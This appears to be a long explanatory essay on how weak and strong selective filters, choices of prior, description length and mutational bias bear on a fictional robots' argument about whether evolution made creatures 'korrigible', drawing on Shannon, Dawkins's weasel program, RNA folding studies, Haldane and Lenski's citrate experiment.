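The correlated filter supplies 3.3 bits in the first round and one bit in each later round. The first round removes most of the competitors that were likely to fail, and those left tend to have what they need to pass. The second round's contribution depends on the filter's strength against these survivors, which may be far below its strength against the original competitors. At the extreme, the same competitors pass every time, and the rounds after the first add nothing. This was the problem with repeating a tuberculosis test on a patient whose blood has a harmless quirk that triggers a positive result.

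In the lottery, whether a losing combination sets off one box doesn't affect whether it sets off the next, so Yudkowsky can add two bits for every box. Filters in arguments about minds are seldom independent in this way. If Trapaucius added rivers and poisonous berries to his story about cliffs, he would not have three independent filters. A child who stays away from the cliff because it loves and copies its mother will stay out of the river for the same reason. Each new danger may remove more of the reckless children, but it doesn't separate korrigible children from loving ones.

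### Competitors that pass equally well

A competitor that passes as often as the target will survive every round alongside it, and this sets a ceiling on the target's probability. Suppose that m competitors have the same prior and the same pass rate as the target. Each contributes 1 to the bottom of the fraction, so

posterior of target ≤ 1 ÷ (m + 1)

however strong the filter is against everything else.

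If ten of the 1,000 competitors pass the filter as often as korrigibility does, a filter with a strength of 10 against the other 990 gives korrigibility a probability of 0.9%. A strength of 1,000 raises this to 8.3%, and a strength of a trillion raises it to 9.1%, or 1/11. By then the filter has practically eliminated the 990, leaving korrigibility and the other ten competitors equally likely.

If even one competitor has the same prior as the target and passes the filter equally well, the target can never be more likely than not. When the priors differ, the target's probability is at most 1/(1 + w), where w is the combined prior weight of the competitors that pass equally well, relative to the target's. If Klurl's mixture of love, imitation and respect were nine times as easy for evolution to reach as korrigibility, and kept children alive just as well, korrigibility's probability could never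 exceed 10%.

To make korrigibility likely, Trapaucius would need a danger that korrigible children survive more often than loving, imitative, respectful children do. The danger would also have to be common enough to affect who left descendants. A small difference in survival can be enough if the filter is applied many times. If the ten best competitors passed 90% as often as korrigibility, a single round would barely help, but 22 independent rounds would give korrigibility a tenfold advantage over each of them.

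### A hundred characters of Shakespeare

The Shakespeare text generator chooses each letter according to the two before it. Klurl says that even a million of these generators would take vastly longer than the lifetime of the universe to produce the complete works. This claim is easy to check for a single passage of 100 characters.

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon measured how predictable English is, using an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. He measured the entropy of a character, which is the average number of bits needed to specify the next character given what the guesser already knows. If the entropy is h bits per character, a typical passage of 100 characters has a probability of about 1 in 2 to the power 100h. Typing at random takes 4.76 bits per character. Someone who knows the two preceding characters needs about 3.1 bits. Shannon thought this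 figure less reliable than his other figures because his table of three-letter sequences left out those that run from one word into the next.

| What the generator takes into account | Bits per character | Bits for 100 characters | Chance of producing the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.76 | 476 | 1 in 10¹⁴³ |
| How common each character is | 4.03 | 403 | 1 in 10¹²¹ |
| The preceding character | 3.32 | 332 | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ |
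| The two preceding characters | 3.1 | 310 | 1 in 10⁹³ |
| About 100 preceding characters | about 1 | about 100 | 1 in 10³⁰ |

Klurl's generators correspond to the fourth row. They are about 2¹⁶⁶, or 10⁵⁰, times more likely to produce the passage than random typing is. Even if a million generators each produced a billion passages a second for 14 billion years, the chance that any of them would produce the right one would be less than 1 in 10⁶⁰. So a process can greatly favour an outcome and still give no reason to expect it.

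The last row gives Klurl's argument less support. Shannon had a person guess a text one letter at a time. Given about 100 preceding letters, the person guessed the next one correctly on the first try 80 times out of 100. From such results, Shannon estimated that specifying the next letter takes between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. Language models give similar figures. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate consistent with 1 bit per character for a model run over 925 stories from Reddit. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that four models came within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters of context, and that their predictions of ordinary web text were still improving at around 10,000 characters.

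At one bit a character, the passage has a chance of about 1 in 10³⁰, and the same million machines would probably produce it within 100 million years. A better grasp of English is therefore enough to make the passage achievable, though slowly, even if the generator doesn't favour this passage in particular. Verse would take longer, since Scheibner and colleagues found poems markedly harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia. A play of 100,000 characters would still need something like 100,000 bits, too many for these machines to produce it. Klurl's conclusion depends on how much his generators know and how long the target is, and he has no comparable figures for evolution and korrigibility.

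A model that memorised *Hamlet* during training could easily reproduce a passage from it. Researchers can guard against this head start by testing models on text written after the models' training ended, which is why Scheibner and colleagues valued BBC news articles with known dates.

### The weasel program

Evolution also differs from a text generator in a way that supports Trapaucius's case. A generator starts each passage from scratch, whereas natural selection keeps what has worked and builds on it. In 1986 the biologist Richard Dawkins demonstrated the difference with a short computer program whose target was a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". The line has 28 characters including spaces, and the chance of typing it at random is about 1 in 10⁴⁰.

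The program starts with 28 random characters and makes many copies, with occasional errors. It picks the copy that most resembles the line, even if the resemblance is slight, and then copies that one. In the three runs Dawkins described, it reached the complete line after 43, 64 and 41 generations.

The mathematician Herbert Wilf and the biologist Warren Ewens analysed a simpler version. In their game, a player guesses every letter of an unknown word, learns which guesses were right, keeps those and guesses the rest again. After r rounds, the chance of having found any given letter is 1 − (1 − 1/K)ʳ, where K is the size of the alphabet, and the chance of having found all L letters is that number to the power L. As Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, showed, the average number of rounds is then approximately

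(log L + 0.577) ÷ log(K/(K − 1)) + ½

For Dawkins's line, with L = 28 and K = 27, this comes to about 104 rounds. A player who had to start over after every failure would need 27²⁸ rounds. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the word's length, so very long words are manageable too. For 20,000 letters from an alphabet of 40, Wilf and Ewens give about 390 rounds.

Dawkins's program still follows the rule about bits. Picking out one string of 28 characters takes 133 bits, and in the run that took 43 generations, the program supplied an average of about three bits per generation. Each small improvement is likely to turn up among the copies, and the program never has to find it again. A typist who got the line right by luck after 10⁴⁰ attempts would have achieved the same 133 bits, which is why one of Yudkowsky's readers wanted the measure to include the number of attempts.

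The bits come from the target line, which Dawkins stored in the program so that every copy could be compared with it. The program would find a different line just as quickly. TalkOrigins' *Claim CF011.1*, which answers a creationist argument, cites a 1998 article objecting that an intelligent programmer had chosen the target sentence in advance. The page replies that Dawkins presented the program as a demonstration of selection, specifically the difference between single-step and cumulative selection, and never as a model of evolution as a whole. Dawkins himself had warned that evolution has no distant goal and that survival and reproduction are its only criteria.

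The weasel program undermines one part of Klurl's analogy, the inference that evolution will miss a small target because a text generator would. Selection can reach a very small target quickly if every step towards it improves fitness, so the rarity of korrigibility among random designs doesn't prove that evolution wouldn't produce it. But Trapaucius still has to show that the steps towards korrigibility improved fitness, and did so more than the steps towards its alternatives. Dawkins could be sure of his result because he had written the filter, whereas Trapaucius has observed only that young fleshlings need to stay alive.

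If the program compared only the first 14 characters with the line, it would soon arrive at "Methinks it is" and stay there, while the other 14 characters went on changing at random. The chance that they read "like a weasel" at any given moment would be 1 in 27¹⁴, or about 1 in 10²⁰, because 27¹⁴ different strings would pass the filter equally well. Running the program for longer would not improve those odds. Similarly, if selection on fleshlings favoured children who stayed close to their parents but did not filter what adults do when a robot asks for their iridium, then Trapaucius has explained the children's behaviour but cannot use that selection to predict the adults' behaviour.

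## Which possibilities count, and how should they be weighted?

Klurl's figure of 1% came from applying a filter of strength 10 to 1,001 outcomes with equal priors. Suppose someone instead divides the outcomes into "korrigible" and "not korrigible" and gives each a prior of one half. The same filter then gives korrigibility a probability of 10/(10 + 1), or 91%. The fleshlings and the selection acting on them are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from how the possibilities were listed.

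Trapaucius prefers the shorter list. When Klurl objects, Trapaucius replies that, by the law of the excluded middle, a thing is either korrigible or it isn't. That is true, but it implies only that the two probabilities add up to 1. "Not korrigible" covers a huge range of minds, including many that accept correction from some people some of the time.

### The cube factory

Both calculations rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. If we know nothing about a die, the rule gives each face a probability of 1/6, and few people would object. But the rule can give conflicting answers when there is more than one natural way to list the possibilities. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen has a well-known example.

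A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot, and we know nothing else about it. How likely is the next cube to have a side of half a foot or less? If we spread the probability evenly over the possible lengths, the answer is 1/2. But a half-foot cube has faces of 1/4 of a square foot, and faces can be anything up to 1 square foot, so spreading the probability evenly over face areas gives 1/4. The same cube has a volume of 1/8 of a cubic foot, out of a maximum of 1 cubic foot, so spreading it evenly over volumes gives 1/8. We applied the principle of indifference correctly each time and got three different answers to the same question.

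How much this matters depends on the filter. Suppose an inspector passes small cubes more often than large ones, and we want to know the probability that a cube that passed is small.

| Spread evenly over | Prior for a small cube | After a filter of strength 10 | After a filter of strength 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side length | 50% | 91% | 99.9% |
| Face area | 25% | 77% | 99.7% |
| Volume | 12.5% | 59% | 99.3% |

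People who disagree about the prior still disagree noticeably after the weak filter, but hardly at all after the strong one. The three priors are fairly close together, though, with less than three bits between the highest odds and the lowest. Other ways of dividing up the possibilities can give priors that differ by far more.

### A hundred ways to be paid

When the Constructors reach the planet, Klurl remarks that it is sometimes better just to say "I don't know". Trapaucius then says he doesn't know whether the fleshlings will give him all of their precious metals, 99.9% of them, 99.8%, and so on down to 90.1%, or nothing. If these 101 possibilities get equal weight, he has a 99% chance of getting more than nine-tenths of the metal. If he had counted in hundredths of a percent, his chance would have been 99.9%. Klurl could make refusal look likely in the same way, by listing a thousand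 different reasons for the fleshlings to refuse.

Klurl answers that in confessing ignorance "the more primitive, more ontologically lower-level possibility-space generally takes precedence". For fleshlings, the lower level is their gene sequences and the resulting brain wiring, so ignorance should be spread over those. Each payment then gets the combined weight of the minds that would make it, and dividing the payments more finely doesn't increase their total weight. Klurl applies the rule only where he is ignorant. He doesn't say "I don't know" about whether the ship will turn into a cloud of quarks in the next instant, because he thinks he does know.

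This answers the joke, but the rule can go badly wrong. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers 1,000 ravens, each either black or white. We have seen 100, all black. The lowest-level description gives the colour of each bird, and 2⁹⁰⁰ such descriptions fit what we have seen. If they are all equally probable, the chance that every raven is black is 1 in 2⁹⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 10²⁷¹. The next raven is as likely to be white as black, however many black ones we have already seen, so nobody who used these weights could learn anything from experience.

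We can learn much more from observation if we start with a coarser description. Suppose we give equal probability to each possible number of black ravens, from none to 1,000, and then divide each number's share equally among the colourings with that many black ravens. After we observe 100 ravens, all black, the probability that all 1,000 are black is 101/1,001, about 10%, and the probability that the next one is black is 101/102, about 99%. Carnap preferred a measure of this sort because it allows learning.

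Giving every colouring equal weight is a strong assumption, even when it is meant to express ignorance. It treats each raven's colour as the result of a separate fair coin toss, but ravens inherit their colour from common ancestors. The same goes for gene sequences, which are mostly copied from a creature's parents. Treating every letter of DNA as an independent toss would give almost all the weight to sequences that no living thing could have. Klurl is right to look below the level of payments, but he can't assume that the possibilities he finds there all have equal weight.

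### Can the principle be repaired?

In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, the philosopher Michael Huemer proposes that when there are several ways to divide up the possibilities, we should spread the probability evenly only over the division that explains the others. If the factory's machine cuts each cube to a chosen length, the length explains the volume, and the probability of a small cube is 1/2. If the machine pours a measured amount of metal into an adjustable mould, the volume explains the length, and the probability is 1/8. For the ravens, some tendency to be black explains the colours of the individual birds, so we spread the probability evenly over the possible strengths of that tendency. This again makes the next raven 99% likely to be black.

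This is a better version of Klurl's rule. His advice tends to work because small parts often explain the behaviour of the whole, but the explanation is what justifies the weights. Huemer calls his solution partial. It gives no answer about the cubes to someone who doesn't know how the machine works. Even when we know which quantity comes first, we may be able to measure it on more than one scale. A tendency to be black could be expressed as a proportion or as odds, and an even spread over one is not an even spread over the other.

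Roger White defends the principle differently, by faulting the judgements people apply it to. His argument can be put in terms of the cubes. Suppose we have no more reason to think that the side is under half a foot than over it. Suppose also that we divide the range of volumes into eight equal parts and have no more reason to believe in any one part than in any other. A side under half a foot means a volume in the lowest eighth. So the lowest eighth is on a par with both the second eighth and the other seven eighths combined. It seems to follow that the second eighth is on a par with a range seven times as wide that includes it, which is absurd. We reached this contradiction without mentioning probabilities, so White concludes that the mistake was in one of the judgements of equal reason, not in the principle.

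Some critics reply that being on a par needn't carry over from one comparison to the next. *Impermissive Bayesianism*, which examines several of White's arguments that a body of evidence permits only one rational degree of belief, concludes that White's defence fails. Even if it succeeds, it is little help in choosing a prior, because it shows that we can't be equally ignorant about both lengths and volumes but doesn't show which of the two judgements to give up.

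Van Fraassen concludes from the history of the problem that neither this principle nor any other rule of logic can assign unique probabilities. Other sceptics doubt that a probability can represent complete ignorance at all. Such a sceptic might give the probability of a small cube as a range, from 1/8 to 1/2, and apply the filter to each end. After the inspector with a strength of 1,000, the range is 99.3% to 99.9%, so the sceptic can predict a small cube as confidently as anyone.

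### Words and bits

Trapaucius also tries to get his prior from simplicity. Under Simplicity's Razor, the machines' version of Occam's razor, a simple theory deserves more belief than a complicated one that fits the observations equally well. He thinks "korrigibility plus errors" is plainly simpler than a mixture of love, imitation and respect. His rule for korrigibility is that each fleshling has a switch that is on for its parents, grandparents and all earlier ancestors, of whom he is the earliest.

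Klurl replies that they ought to count bits, not words. "Korrigibility" is a single syllable in their language, but in their program listings it takes many bytes of code and many kilobytes of data. It feels simple to Trapaucius because he already has the code inside him and needs only the name to predict what a korrigible mind will do. Natural selection didn't start with that code, so korrigibility was not a single option it could switch on.

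Computer scientists have a formal version of this idea. Let U be a universal computer, which can run any program once we translate it into U's language. The description length of x, written K(x), is the number of bits in the shortest program that makes U output x. A string of a million zeros has a very short description, but the results of a million coin tosses almost always need a program of about a million bits, because the program has to list them.

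The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, turns description lengths into probabilities. Imagine feeding U a program written by tossing a fair coin for every bit. The prior probability of x is the chance that U outputs x:

prior of x = sum of 2^(−length of p) over every program p that outputs x

A 20-bit program comes up with probability 1 in 2²⁰, because U stops reading after 20 tosses. Each additional bit halves the chance, so the shortest programs contribute most, and the prior of x is roughly 2^(−K(x)). For the ravens, a short program can print "all black", while a typical colouring of the unseen birds needs about 900 bits. The universal prior therefore gives uniformity far more weight than a typical colouring, so induction works.

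This weighting still applies the principle of indifference. It gives equal probabilities to 0 and 1 at each place in the program, and the preference for simple outcomes follows from that. Its defenders regard this as a neutral starting point. Critics answer that a strong preference for short programs is a substantial claim about the world and must be justified by correct predictions.

Description length also depends on the computer. The invariance theorem limits how much. Suppose V is another universal computer, and someone writes an interpreter of c bits that lets U run V's programs. Putting the interpreter in front of a program for V makes it a program for U, so for every x

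K(x) on U ≤ K(x) on V + c

and a similar limit holds in the other direction. The constant c is the same for every x. If x takes billions of bits to describe and the interpreter takes 1,000, the choice of computer hardly affects the length in proportion. But adding 1,000 bits to a description divides its prior by 2¹⁰⁰⁰. When the hypotheses are only about as long as the interpreter, the choice of computer can reverse which of them is simpler.

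Trapaucius could build a computer that proves him right. Suppose korrigibility takes 10 kilobytes on U, or 80,000 bits. He adds one instruction to U. If a program begins with 1, the computer outputs the complete code for a korrigible mind, and if it begins with 0, the computer runs the rest as an ordinary program for U. The new computer is also universal. Korrigibility now takes one bit, and everything else takes one bit more than before. The new computer's universal prior gives korrigibility at least a 50% chance before anyone has looked at a fleshling, while U's gives it about 1 in 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰. The invariance theorem holds for this pair of computers too, but the constant is about 80,000 bits because the interpreter has to contain the code for korrigibility.

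Most people would say that Trapaucius's computer is rigged, but it is hard to turn that reaction into a rule. Showing that U is simpler requires a language for describing computers, and Trapaucius can propose one that has a short word for his. With enough evidence this wouldn't matter, since people who start with different computers come to make nearly the same predictions. When Trapaucius asks why planets couldn't be obeying a million rules other than gravity, Klurl answers that they follow their law so exactly that no equally simple rival fits. The Constructors have no comparable evidence about fleshlings, because they have to decide about the shields before anyone has seen a fleshling meet its maker. They also can't calculate the description lengths, because no program can find the shortest description of everything. The best they could do is find a short program and say that the true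 length is no greater.

Trapaucius has a good reply to the point about kilobytes. His own code for korrigibility is long, but it has a simple explanation, which is that his parent wanted him to be korrigible and wrote the code. He says natural selection would likewise have written whatever code it needed. He is right that a complicated result can have a short description, as when a short program prints a million digits of pi. If natural selection on that planet reliably produced korrigibility, a description of the planet and its history would already determine it, and korrigibility would take no further bits to specify. But the two of them are arguing about whether selection does produce korrigibility, and Trapaucius assumes the answer when he uses the word to describe what selection was aiming at.

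Klurl's mixture of love, imitation and respect would also take kilobytes of code, and he never estimates how many. Three instincts might need more code than one. Counting bits removes the advantage that Trapaucius claimed for korrigibility, but it doesn't give Klurl's mixture an advantage either.

### Sequences and shapes

Molecular biologists can calculate the weights for the shapes of RNA molecules. RNA is a chain of four kinds of unit, written G, C, U and A. The chain folds back on itself where units pair up, and "shape" here means the pattern of pairs, called the secondary structure. A computer program can predict the shape from the sequence. Many sequences fold into the same shape, so we can spread the probability evenly over shapes or evenly over sequences. Mutation changes the sequence, which is a physical reason to spread it over sequences.

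*The structure of the genotype-phenotype map* (Dingle, Schaper and Louis, 2015) compares the two measures. The roughly one trillion sequences of 20 letters fold into just over 11,000 shapes, and only 5% of those shapes take up 58% of the sequences. The bias grows with length. At 55 letters there are about four trillion possible shapes, and 0.1% of them take up about 75% of the sequences. The average shape in that group has about 3,000 times as many sequences as the average shape outside it, so someone who counted shapes would misjudge the odds between the two by more than 11 bits.

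One copy of every possible 126-letter sequence would weigh more than the visible universe. Most of these sequences form only about two in a million of the possible shapes, but that is still roughly 10²⁴ shapes. Using the right measure can therefore rule out nearly all outcomes and still leave far too many to predict which one will occur.

Dingle and colleagues then checked which measure better matches the RNA found in living things. For 20-letter RNA they used 7,327 sequences from the fruit fly, and for longer chains they used a database of natural, functional RNA that doesn't code for proteins. The natural molecules closely resembled randomly chosen sequences, and looked very different from randomly chosen shapes, in the number of sequences per shape, the number of paired stretches and the resistance to mutation. Selection has certainly acted on these molecules, but Dingle and colleagues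 suggest that many of the common shapes are good enough for the jobs the molecules do. If so, selection is a weak filter among the common shapes, and the posterior stays close to the prior.

A 2025 preprint, *RNA secondary structures are conserved but random*, reaches the same result with four large datasets. It found that, to a first approximation, natural shapes are statistically indistinguishable from those of a fairly small set of random sequences. Selection often preserves a shape once a molecule depends on it, because mutations that disrupt the shape do harm, but this doesn't imply that selection picked that shape from the alternatives. The preprint found one possible sign of adaptation in archaea, a group of single-celled organisms, whose ribosomal RNA has slightly simpler and more robust shapes than expected from the random sequences.

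These findings also count against a careless version of Klurl's argument. In the early years of molecular biology, Frank Salisbury doubted that evolution could work, because the number of possible sequences is vast and he thought useful ones were probably very rare. John Maynard Smith replied that many mutations leave the outcome unchanged, so a population can move from sequence to sequence without losing what already works. Dingle and colleagues add that useful shapes aren't rare among those that mutation easily reaches. Salisbury was right that the space of sequences is vast, but he weighted the possibilities wrongly. The review *From genotypes to organisms* (2020) notes that many people have inferred from the same vastness that the course of evolution was mostly an accident and wouldn't happen again. Louis's 2016 paper, *Contingency, convergence and hyper-astronomical numbers in biological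 evolution*, examines that inference, and the RNA results give a reason to doubt it. The hammerhead ribozyme, an RNA molecule that cuts itself, occurs throughout life and has emerged repeatedly in laboratory experiments. The 13 natural examples with 55 letters all have shapes about as abundant as one would expect from random sequences.

### When the fitter shape never arrives

The weights matter even when the filter strongly favours one outcome, because selection can act only on variants that have appeared. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, simulated populations of RNA molecules and measured how long each new shape took to turn up. The time was roughly inversely proportional to the share of mutations that produce the shape. With 20-letter RNA, the population found the most common shapes in about 1,000 generations, but after two billion it still hadn't found 42% of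 the shapes that were a single mutation away from some sequence with the starting shape. Schaper and Louis estimated that finding all of them would take more than 10¹³ generations.

Schaper and Louis then simulated competition between a common shape and a rare one. A population of 1,000 molecules, each 12 letters long, started with one shape and could evolve into either of two better ones. About 6.7% of mutations from the starting shape led to the common alternative and 0.15% to the rare one, a ratio of about 45 to 1. They gave the common shape a fitness advantage of 0.2% over the starting shape, gave the rare shape an equal or larger advantage, and ran the simulation until one of the two had taken over. The common shape was much more likely to take over, even when the rare one was much fitter. Often the rare shape had not appeared by the time the common one took over, and no single mutation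 led from one to the other.

The result fits the formula for the posterior, with the rate of arrival in place of the prior and the chance of taking over as the pass rate. Population geneticists often treat a new mutant's chance of taking over as proportional to its advantage, if the advantage is small. Under that rule, the rare shape would need about 45 times the common shape's advantage, or roughly 9%, for the two outcomes to be equally likely. Schaper and Louis found that the rule can understate the common shape's chances. When mutations are rare, the population stays near one sequence for a long time, so a shape that is easy to reach from that sequence tends to arise several times in quick succession.

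Dawkins's weasel program avoids this difficulty because each letter is equally likely to change into any other. If changes to "w" had been a million times rarer than the rest, the program would have been stuck for a long time at "Methinks it is like a _easel", with some other letter in the gap. Trapaucius's argument requires that korrigibility be useful to young fleshlings, and also that mutation produced it before something else solved the problem well enough.

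Description length has some bearing on which shapes are common. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026), a review, lists a strong bias towards simple forms among the known properties of the maps from genes to organisms. The proposed explanation is that a simple, symmetrical structure takes less information to encode, so random mutation is more likely to produce it. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports the same bias in Dawkins's biomorphs, branching figures that a computer draws from a short list of numbers. The common biomorphs all have short descriptions. This doesn't mean that every simple form is common, so mutation might seldom produce corrigibility even if it were simple in the relevant sense.

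### Weights for minds

No one can yet do for minds what Dingle and colleagues did for RNA. Biologists can study the whole range of possible variation only for fairly simple maps, and the map from a creature's genes to its motives is not that simple. Researchers have estimated comparable weights for some neural networks, but the Constructors have no such figures for fleshlings. Klurl assumes that korrigible minds start with a small share of the probability, but a single outcome can have a large share. For RNA chains of 20 letters, the shape with no pairs is one of more than 11,000, but about a third of all sequences produce it.

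Klurl doesn't need a measure over every possible mind. A single competitor with the same prior and pass rate is enough to keep korrigibility's probability at or below a half, however finely anyone divides the two outcomes. If someone split the mixture of love, imitation and respect into a hundred versions with different amounts of love, and gave every item on the list equal weight, korrigibility's share would fall from a half to about 1%. Under a measure, the hundred versions share the weight that the mixture already had, so korrigibility stays at a half. For the same reason, Klurl's thousand competitors count against korrigibility only if each has substantial weight of its own. He seems to have meant this, since he describes them as having high prior probability, but he names only one.

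He takes that possibility seriously because selection rewards care for relatives. That reason does bear on what evolution would easily reach, but it is fairly weak, since he is extending results about simple replicators to creatures with minds.

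## What do evolution and breeding show about weak and strong filters?

Biologists have applied weak and strong filters to bacteria, beetles and foxes and counted how often the favoured outcome occurred. The results vary widely. Helpful mutations usually die out soon after they appear. Eleven of twelve populations of laboratory bacteria have had a food source available since 1988 without evolving the ability to eat it. But Russian breeders needed only a few decades to turn farm foxes that snapped at people into ones that lick people's hands.

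### Most helpful mutations disappear

A new mutation starts out in one individual, which may freeze, starve or fail to find a mate for reasons unrelated to the mutation. In 1927, in the fifth part of *A Mathematical Theory of Natural and Artificial Selection*, the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out how often a helpful mutation survives this early danger. Suppose carriers leave 1 + s surviving offspring for every one that other individuals leave, so that s is the mutation's advantage. Haldane found that in a large population, if s is small, a single new copy has a probability of about 2s of reaching fixation, which means that the whole population carries it.

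The derivation is short. Assume that the population stays the same size and that the number of copies a carrier leaves follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1 + s. Let p be the chance that one copy's line of descent never dies out. Each copy in the next generation founds a line with the same chance p, so the number of lasting lines is also Poisson, with an average of (1 + s)p. The original line dies out only if that number is zero, which gives

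1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p)

When p and s are small, the right-hand side is close to 1 − (1 + s)p + p²/2, and solving for p gives 2s.

For an advantage of 3%, the rule gives 6% and the full equation gives 5.8%. So a mutation that selection clearly favours disappears about 94 times in 100. Its chance of disappearing in the first generation is 36%, only slightly lower than the 37% for a mutation that has no effect.

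Yet this filter is very strong when measured by how much it multiplies the odds. In a population of a million bacteria, a new mutation with no effect has a one in a million chance of taking over, because every cell is equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole future population. An advantage of 3% raises that chance to almost 6%, which multiplies the odds by about 60,000. That is nearly 16 bits of selection, but reaching even odds would have required almost 20.

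A mutation that keeps arising is more likely to succeed eventually. If each occurrence independently has a 6% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95%. How long that takes depends on population size. If the mutation occurs once in every million births, a population of a million will produce it 50 times in about 50 generations, whereas a population of a thousand will need about 50,000 generations.

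Haldane's calculation applies to a mutation spreading through an otherwise unchanging population. In a real population, other helpful mutations are spreading at the same time. Bacteria mostly reproduce by copying themselves whole, so two helpful mutations in different cells usually can't combine, and the descendants of one cell crowd out those of the other. A mutation with a small advantage may therefore die out even after surviving its first few generations.

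### Citrate in twelve flasks

The biologist Richard Lenski began his long-term evolution experiment in 1988 with twelve identical populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid, where it grows back a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations. The bacteria use up the liquid's small supply of glucose within hours. The liquid also contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate, another possible food. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) explains that the citrate comes from a recipe other scientists devised for a different purpose, and that later laboratories never removed it.

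*E. coli* can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present. It has a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but it switches that gene on only when there is no oxygen. A cell that could use citrate in the presence of oxygen would have a large food supply to itself, so citrate use would be among the traits that selection favours most in these flasks.

For more than 30,000 generations no population evolved the ability to use citrate, although billions of mutations had occurred in each. In 2008 Blount, Borland and Lenski reported that cells with a weak form of this ability had appeared in one population by generation 31,500. Strong citrate users had appeared by generation 33,000, and that population then grew several times larger.

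The delay had two likely explanations. The ability might depend on one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time in any flask, or on earlier mutations that this population had happened to collect. Lenski's laboratory regularly freezes samples of every population, so Zachary Blount could test both explanations by thawing old bacteria and letting them evolve again. Blount (2011) reports in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* that no citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 samples from the first 15,000 generations. Samples from later generations were significantly more likely to produce them. A rare mutation that could happen at any time would have been equally likely in early and late samples, so Blount concluded that the ability depended on the population's history.

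Leon and colleagues then measured the benefit of each step. The first step was a duplication that put a second copy of the transporter gene beside a switch that works in oxygen. It let the cell take in a little citrate, but the cell had to export another useful molecule, such as succinate, in exchange. A cell could use all of the citrate only after a further mutation let it recapture succinate. The large advantage required both mutations, so the first had to persist without it until the second occurred.

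The first step gave only a slight advantage, which Leon and colleagues estimated at 2.2% in the bacteria where it evolved and about 1% in the original strain. The lower figure is close to the smallest difference their method could detect. By Haldane's rule, a mutation with a 1% advantage has roughly a 2% chance of lasting, though the daily dilution changes the exact figure. In the early years of the experiment, it also competed with many mutations that gave a larger advantage by improving growth on glucose.

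The first step later became harmful, lowering fitness by about 5% in typical members of the lineage from about generation 10,000 to generation 20,000. Leon and colleagues added it to 23 other strains frozen at various times. It was harmful in 11 of them, and in five of those it lowered fitness by more than 20%. By generation 29,000, further mutations had made it beneficial again, raising fitness by about 2.4%. The bacteria had by then made most of the big improvements in their use of glucose, so 2.4% was among the largest advantages still available.

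The change in between seems to have involved acetate, a waste product that the bacteria had evolved to eat. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* reports that this adaptation altered the cell's metabolism so that access to citrate, previously harmful, became slightly helpful. Even after the citrate users became the majority, a group of bacteria that couldn't use citrate survived alongside them.

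In the last stage of Dawkins's weasel program, every correct letter improves the score regardless of the other letters. The benefit of the citrate mutation depended on which other mutations were present, and for ten thousand generations selection would have removed it.

### The same ability in weeks

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), at the University of Idaho, found in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection* that citrate use could evolve much faster. They kept bacteria in flasks where citrate was the only food, or where a little glucose or glycerol ran out on the first day, leaving only citrate for the rest of the week. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants. In most of the flasks that started with glucose or glycerol, citrate use first appeared after 12 to 30 generations, and strong citrate use followed within 100.

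In a direct selection only the desired mutant can grow, while in a screen its parent can grow too. Under direct selection the competitors' pass rate is close to zero, so the filter is very strong. Lenski's flasks amounted to a screen, because each daily transfer gave every cell fresh glucose. A cell that could also use some citrate gained a few hours of slow growth before the next transfer.

The speed also depended on the strain. Van Hofwegen and colleagues mostly used K-12, a common laboratory strain. At Lenski's citrate concentration, 15 of 16 K-12 flasks produced citrate users within nine weeks, compared with 6 of 12 flasks of Lenski's own strain. Five of those six flasks contained glycerol instead of glucose, so Lenski's strain succeeded only once on glucose, the sugar Lenski used. The citrate users from his strain also had only the weak ability. The figure of 100 generations for strong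 citrate use therefore applies to K-12, and Van Hofwegen and colleagues only predicted that Lenski's strain would develop strong use with more time.

Lenski's strain has a defect in the system that normally turns on succinate recapture, so it needs an extra mutation that K-12 doesn't. This partly explains why the ability took so long to appear in his flasks. But Blount found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the strain, while the Idaho group got weak ones from the same strain in half of its flasks. The group attributes this to a long wait with nothing but citrate, which lets cells with extra copies of the transporter gene multiply. Extra copies are a common type of mutation, and once many cells have them, one of those cells is much more likely to undergo the rarer rearrangement that turns the gene on properly. Daily transfers to fresh glucose would remove the cells with extra copies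 before this could happen.

Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that the rarity of citrate use was an artefact of Lenski's conditions, and denied that any "new genetic information" had evolved. Blount and Lenski replied on Lenski's blog, and Sandwalk's *An Intelligent Design Creationist disputes the evolution of citrate utilization* (2016) quotes their main points. Blount and Lenski accepted the experiments but called the interpretations "unscientific and unbecoming". They had themselves seen citrate users arise in weeks when they put suitable bacteria on plates containing only citrate. They argued that faster evolution under other conditions doesn't make the ability any less rare in the long-term experiment. They also pointed out that a new book contains new information even though it consists of old letters and words. Scott Minnich, who led the Idaho work, is a fellow of the Discovery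 Institute's Center for Science and Culture, which promotes intelligent design. His affiliation has sharpened the quarrel but doesn't affect the experimental results.

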